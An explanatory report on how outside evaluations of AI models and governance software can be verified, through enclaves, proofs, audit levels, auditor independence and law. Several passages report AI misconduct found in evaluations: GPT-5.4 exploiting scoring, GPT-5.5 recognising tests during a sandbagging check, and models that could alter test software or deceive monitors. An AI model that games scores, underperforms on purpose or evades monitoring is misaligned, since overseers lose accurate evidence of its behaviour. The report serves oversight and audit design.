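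In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that tests using only inputs and outputs can miss hidden weaknesses, and that outside testers need to examine a model's internal workings. They include secure enclaves among the safeguards that could make this acceptable to developers. One of their levels of access lets a tester run any process on a model without copying its parameters. The approved-list method could support a restricted form of this, since the tester brings its own code. According to Trask and colleagues, AVERI's part of the pilot used only questions and answers.

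CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the agreement as a way to study tests where the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential.

### What Google still controlled

Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the testers' questions. The limits that Trask and colleagues list support a more cautious claim.

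An enclave normally protects its user because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so it was the one party that must not see the questions. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* separates attestation into three jobs: a manufacturer vouches for the device, the device produces signed claims, and a verifier checks them. The pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report, so Google took part in two of the three jobs.

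Google also supplied code that outsiders could not fully check. AVERI could not inspect all of Gemini's software, and the approved list did not cover all of it, because rewriting it to use only open-source operations would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted these gaps. The enclave's operating system has public source code, and an outside party has validated how Google builds it, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because each one requires Google's private signing keys.

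None of this suggests that Google read the questions. The arrangement still makes an accidental leak much less likely than sending the questions through Google's ordinary service would, because they never enter logs that a company might later use for training data. Accidental leaks are one of the main problems that Trask and colleagues set out to solve. But the testers still relied partly on Google's word for protection against deliberate copying, and a double-blind test should remove the need for that trust.

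Google could easily run the next test on another company's cloud and let the tester use a verifier that Google does not control. If enclaves protect secrets from the cloud company as effectively as Google's announcement implies, Gemini would be safe there too. The uninspected code would still be a problem, and fixing that would probably be expensive.

### When the hashes match but the software is unsafe

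*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that even a genuine attestation confirms which software is running but does not guarantee that it is free of flaws or hidden back doors.

In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its review of an enclave service that Meta built so that WhatsApp users could send private messages to an AI model. The firm found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough to let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. In one, the system loaded configuration files after it had taken the hash, so a malicious employee could have used such a file to load extra code and users would still have seen the correct hash. Trail of Bits also describes how the problems were fixed. The review shows the value of reading the code as well as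 checking the signature.

Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Full Trust Alchemist* that attestation for this type of cloud enclave records the state of the software when it starts and misses later changes. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to alter its own test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt immediately. That would require measuring the software throughout the test, but start-up hashes measure it only at the start.

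### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. It is a piece of data which shows that a calculation was correct while keeping some of its inputs secret. A vendor could use one to prove a test score as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a hash of its software and a hash of its test cases.
2. It translates the software and the scoring rule into a very long list of additions and multiplications.
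3. It runs the test and records every intermediate result.
4. A proving program turns this record into a short proof that the software and cases behind the two hashes produce the published score.
5. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, usually within seconds.

In one common type of proof, the proving program encodes the whole calculation in a polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and a single wrong step would give a different polynomial. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d have the same value for at most d values of x, so the checker can test the calculation quickly by picking x at random. If d is a million and there are about 2²⁵⁰ possible choices of x, a false calculation has practically no chance of passing.

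*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies this idea to test results. Its proofs show that a model with fixed, secret parameters achieved a stated score on public test data. In principle, a proof could hide the questions too, by using the published hash in place of the cases.

The main obstacle is the computing needed to create a proof. In *zkLLM*, also from 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 test questions would take about ten days on one machine. Newer methods may well be faster, but the models companies now want to test are much larger. Another weakness is that the translation in step 2 usually rounds a model's numbers, so the version in the proof may behave slightly differently from the original.

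Proofs are more promising for governance software made of ordinary rules, which needs far less computation than a language model. For PCAA, a proof could show that some fixed version of the software scores 1.000 on some fixed set of 96 traces. An enclave could give readers who trust the chip maker similar evidence with much less computation. Either would show that the score is not invented, but it would not show that the cases are fair or their labels right, just as a proof of the score on the mislabelled ten-case test would not. A vendor that publishes a proof should therefore also open a sample of the cases to an auditor.

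### Linking the test to the product

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can establish exactly which version of a model took the test. Neither shows that customers get the same version. This matters because the tested and released versions of o3 and Llama 4 Maverick differed greatly. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may have a reason to swap versions if the changes that help a model pass an audit also make it less useful to customers.

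They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. A dishonest vendor could attach the same identifier to a different version, but a signed identifier lets customers detect this by tying the identifier to a hash of the software. The tester signs a statement that the version with a particular hash got a particular score on a particular test. The product runs in an enclave and supplies its own signed hash when a customer connects. If the two hashes differ, the customer knows that the score belongs to another version. A customer that runs the software on its own computers can hash the file it received.

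Parts of this system already exist. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the software around it and its standing instructions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the benchmark inside an enclave and then letting users confirm that they are using the model that passed. Its prototype used the open model Llama 3.1.

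For governance software, the hash must cover the rules and thresholds as well as the program, since a vendor can change a product's decisions by editing one number. The WhatsApp audit shows what can happen when configuration files are left out of the hash. But a vendor that updates its rules weekly would then get a new hash each week, and nobody will repeat a full test that often. Separate hashes for the program, the rules and the connections would at least show a customer which part had changed. The customer could then accept a small rule update without a new test and ask for one when the program changes.

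The signed statement should identify the test just as precisely. Trask and colleagues refer to version 1.0 of AILuminate in one passage and version 1.4 in another, perhaps because the questions and the marking criteria come from different releases. The statement should also list the facts that the software received about each action during the test, because matching hashes do not show that a customer's systems give the software the same facts.

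## Who verifies, who pays, and what the law requires

A sealed computer can prove which software took a test, but it cannot make an outside tester publish a bad result, and a tester that depends on the company it examines may prefer not to. Experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat clearly shows this problem. Outside auditors who measured factory pollution there filed false reports on a large scale.

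### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to hire a certified firm to measure it each year. The scheme had sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

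Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and followed all the plants for two years. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
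2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, then about $900.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

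The other plants kept the old system and paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. Most plants in the sample made textiles, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors therefore probably wrote their reports without taking all the measurements.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

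| Late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The 5% is the original 28.8% minus the estimated improvement of 23.4 percentage points.

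Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the back-check readings, gives a result in the same direction but is less certain (p = 0.12). The false reports therefore seem to have come mainly from the way the market worked, since many of the same firms reported more truthfully when the terms changed.

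Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator punished large violations most severely. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

### How far the result applies to AI

The researchers tested all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution under the new system jumped just as accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

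Research on credit ratings is consistent with this. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

An AI developer that hires its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest, but the Gujarat results do not show how many AI evaluations are too lenient. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat also had three things that AI evaluation mostly lacks: a standard way to measure each pollutant, a regulator that acted on the results, and dozens of interchangeable audit firms. AI evaluators tend to specialise, for example in deception or biological risks, so assigning them at random could send the wrong expert.

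Back-checks, however, should work better for governance software than they did for factories. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings. Rule-based software should give the same decision whenever it gets the same request and facts. If a second laboratory reran 20% of the first one's cases on the same version and got different decisions, one of them would have made a mistake or misreported. The second laboratory should also label the cases itself, without seeing the first one's labels.

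### What an evaluator needs besides access

Large AI developers have begun to promise outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of such access useful. Even full access gives a buyer very little to rely on if the evaluator may not choose the tests or publish the findings.

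*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for what evaluators should get. It recommends that outside auditors use non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits. The proposals mostly adapt existing rules from finance, aviation and other industries, so readers can judge them against those industries' experience.

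**Access.** An auditor may only be able to send requests to a system and read its answers (black-box access), or may also see some (gray-box) or all (white-box) of its internal workings. Deeper access can change what a result means. In a test described in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when led to expect that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of the samples that it had identified the situation as a test. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave outside a test.

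Useful access to governance software would include its rules and thresholds, records of past incidents, and the ability to switch parts off. An outsider with this access to PCAA could run the combinations of parts that Wang did not report.

**Choice of tests.** Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of just validating the ones a company has chosen. Who picks the test cases matters most when the system passes. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse with malicious requests supplied by OpenAI, and OpenAI reports that the institute found one method of attack that worked across them. That result is strong evidence of a weakness even though OpenAI chose the requests, but a pass would have been less convincing because OpenAI might have left out requests its protections handled badly.

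**Funding.** OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues support the last condition but consider it insufficient, since an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring in the next contract or access to the next model. They add several safeguards:

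- Lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit.
- No single client provides too much of an audit firm's income. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%, though AI may need a higher one because there are so few large developers.
- Audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor wait for a period before working on that developer's audits.

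Insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could also pay instead of the developer. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

**Freedom to publish.** OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under one excerpt, an assessor may use its work for research and academic publication only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so as worded it would also let the company refuse a report because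 it was embarrassing. The excerpts also make the terms of the agreement confidential, and a reader who sees no report may not know whether an assessor wrote one.

The Gujarat experiment and OpenAI's terms differ on nearly every point that affects independence.

| | Gujarat's new system | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | OpenAI invites assessors |
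| Who pays | A central pool | OpenAI, unless the assessor declines |
| What the payment depends on | Accuracy, from the second year | Never the results |
| Who gets the findings | The regulator and the plant | OpenAI, and the public if OpenAI approves |

The terms would not prevent OpenAI's assessors from writing a lenient report, so readers have to rely on the assessors' reputation for rigour. The comparison with Gujarat does not show that they slant their reports as the auditors there did. Several have published unwelcome findings, such as the attack on GPT-5.5's protections, and organisations that depend on a reputation for rigour have more to lose than firms that sold reports below cost.

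Under the IEEE criteria for independence, an assessor working on these terms could have technical independence and might have some managerial independence, but it would lack financial independence unless it declined payment.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit that meets all these conditions can still be too short or shallow to support a strong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

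| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of one system and see a few internal documents. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Auditors also see some internal workings, logs and incident records, and interview staff. | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
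| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring. | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

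Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and hoped AAL-2 would be by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The AALs describe how much an auditor takes on trust, while the five-level scale for checking a published score describes who controls the test and who supplies the cases. An AAL-1 auditor who runs a private set of questions is working at level 4 on that scale, but still accepts most of the company's statements about its system and would not notice if customers got a different version. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Somebody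 other than the audited company must pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. This is not required at the lower levels, so an audit there could fall short of independent verification even if the auditor did excellent work.

The proposal was written for companies that train very large models. A governance product made of ordinary rules has no hidden training runs and far fewer internal parts to inspect, so an audit should cost much less. The main lesson that carries over is to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A laboratory that tests only a vendor's decision engine has not tested the connections that supply the engine with facts, or checked whether the customer's staff approve every request without reading it.

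Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically if any of them changes. They recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, an extra review after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change overnight. A governance vendor's rules and thresholds can change that quickly, so they also call for automatic monitoring.

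### How a modest audit can turn into a large claim

Brundage and colleagues give a cautious example of an AAL-1 conclusion, in which auditors test a system for three weeks through the company's ordinary interface and find no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A marketing department could shorten this to "independently audited and safe against cyber misuse", which leaves out the three weeks and the limited access and turns a failure to find evidence into a finding of safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such a brief engagement an audit.

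Different kinds of outside work can also look alike in an announcement. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it investigated how dangerous the model could become if somebody retrained it for harmful purposes. Outside assessors reviewed the method and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations. They did not repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment. OpenAI accurately called this a methodology review. If it had written only that "third parties assessed the model", most readers would have thought the assessors had tested the model themselves.

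In one even narrower review, METR read the full and public versions of an Anthropic risk report and stated publicly whether the deletions were reasonable. This service is useful and cheap. A governance vendor could let an outsider read its full test report and confirm that the public summary omits no bad results, though this would not show that the test itself was any good.

### What a useful test report contains

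OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a test can be meant to support. It recommends that each report state exactly which kind applies, because different claims need different set-ups.

| Claim | Set-up it requires | Example for governance software |
|---|---|---|
| One system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both | PCAA makes fewer mistakes than static rules |
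| A system can do something | The strongest realistic set-up | The software can recognise a public address in every common format |
| A safeguard withstands attack | The strongest realistic attacker, with a stated budget | The software stops an agent that is trying to leak a file |

Wang's comparison of PCAA with static rules is a claim of the first kind. It would fail OpenAI's standard if the static rules could not output "simulate first", because the two methods would not have been tested on the same task.

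Claims about safeguards depend heavily on the budget used in testing. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was only a lower bound on what the model could do. A governance product's block rate depends on the budget in a similar way. Suppose the software stops 99% of an agent's attempts to publish a confidential file, and the agent can make 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A report that gives only the 99% omits this chance, which is the number a buyer needs most. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of one success, which here is the cost of about 100 attempts.

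A report should also explain how the testers looked for faults that can distort a score. OpenAI lists refusals, contamination, broken questions, deliberate underperformance and shortcuts that earn points without the intended work. Checking for these can change a result substantially. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the scoring, which an automatic rerun would have missed, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

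OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one test of its models through Codex, its own coding program, arguing that a bare interface can make a model look weaker than it is. This gives OpenAI some influence over the test. That influence is fairly harmless in a test for dangerous abilities, because a stronger set-up makes the model look more dangerous, but it would make OpenAI look better in a test that customers use to choose a product. Requiring Codex as a minimum and letting evaluators add other set-ups seems a reasonable compromise.

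The playbook covers how to run and describe a test, but not who should pay the evaluator or who may publish. A report could therefore follow all of its advice even if the developer chose the evaluator, paid them and edited the report.

### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to refuse some requests, though most of the reasons justify a different form of access more than they justify none.

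The most serious concern is theft of a model's parameters, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access adds to the risk. Companies in other industries protect similar secrets by having outsiders work on site, on monitored devices, under strict confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean teams" that companies use before a merger, in which a few people read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Sealed computers, as in the double-blind pilot with Google's Gemini, can reduce the number of people who need to see confidential material.

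Cost and equipment also limit independent verification. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fully repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing, and may be impossible if the tests depend on confidential methods or on systems the company cannot share securely. The AAL-2 approach of repeating only a sample partly addresses this objection. The objection is weak for governance software, because PCAA's whole benchmark takes about a thirtieth of a second to run at its published speed.

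Developers want to read reports before publication because evaluators make mistakes, and a false alarm could unfairly harm a developer. Brundage and colleagues agree that a company should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, as long as it cannot unduly influence the conclusions. If the company has 30 days to comment and the evaluator has the final say, the company can correct errors and the evaluator can print the company's objections beside the findings. A veto would also let the company suppress correct findings.

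Some secrecy protects the evaluators' work, since publishing a test in full could spoil it for the next model. Brundage and colleagues therefore accept shortened public reports if the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the complete version. Privacy and export laws can also prevent a developer from sharing particular data, even with a trusted evaluator.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the most advanced AI systems at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Many of the experts who could join them own shares in the companies they would assess. Excluding everyone with ties to those companies might leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees help with narrow technical questions but not lead an audit.

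If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they recommend that the auditor count the missing evidence against the company (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditors may. A buyer can apply the same rule to a governance vendor. A vendor that will not show its test cases to anyone, even on its own premises under a confidentiality agreement, cannot use the usual excuse that publication would help its competitors.

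### Who has to submit to evaluation

Few laws require any of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that matter in AI policy but host no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the European Union but not the United States or China. Only 22% of the provisions found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Several governments have set up bodies to test AI systems, but almost none of them can act on what they find. The paper is a working draft, with data up to July 30, 2026.

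The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter ones for those that carry systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and signing it earns them a presumption of compliance. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the code requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. However, this requirement depends on whether the company can find qualified evaluators, and so few are available that a company might plausibly report finding none. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

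California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Schwab and colleagues say its duties concern catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. A vendor of rule-based governance software trains no such model, and neither this law nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models would require an outside test of its product. If the software relies on another company's large language model, these rules apply to that company's model. An evaluation of that model would not show whether the vendor's software blocks the right actions.

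Advertising law applies much more broadly. The US Federal Trade Commission expects a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Its case against Workado, over the 98% accuracy claim for an AI-text detector, did not depend on the size of any model, and the same principle covers companies that sell governance software. A seller that lacked a reasonable basis when it published a number can violate this standard even if the number later turns out to be right. The seller does not have to publish its evidence, so withholding a test corpus is not unlawful in itself. But a small test that supports a narrow claim may not be a reasonable basis for a broad one. A perfect score on 24 hand-picked seeds could support "our software made no mistakes on our 24 test scenarios" much more easily than "our software stops data leaks".

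| Rule or promise | Binding? | Whom it covers | Does it reach a vendor of rule-based governance software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, though the code of practice is optional | Developers of such models | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of models above the computing threshold | No |
| US rule on advertising claims | Yes | Sellers that make factual claims | Yes |
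| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | No | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | No |

Unlike the EU's rules, a promise about embedded evaluators is voluntary, so the company that made it can narrow or withdraw it. The company's contract with the evaluators determines what they may see and publish. Such a promise can still go further than the law in practice, because no law outside the EU in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires developers to accept even an ordinary evaluation.

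Most buyers of governance software will therefore have to use contracts to get what the law does not give them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and a private company can do the same in its contracts. A contract could let the buyer choose the tester, require the vendor to supply the exact version on offer, and allow the buyer to share the results with other customers. This may be expensive for one buyer, but a group of buyers could pay into a common fund, assign testers themselves, and pay a second laboratory to repeat a random fifth of the work, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The local governments that already share vendors' FactSheets through the GovAI Coalition could form such a group.
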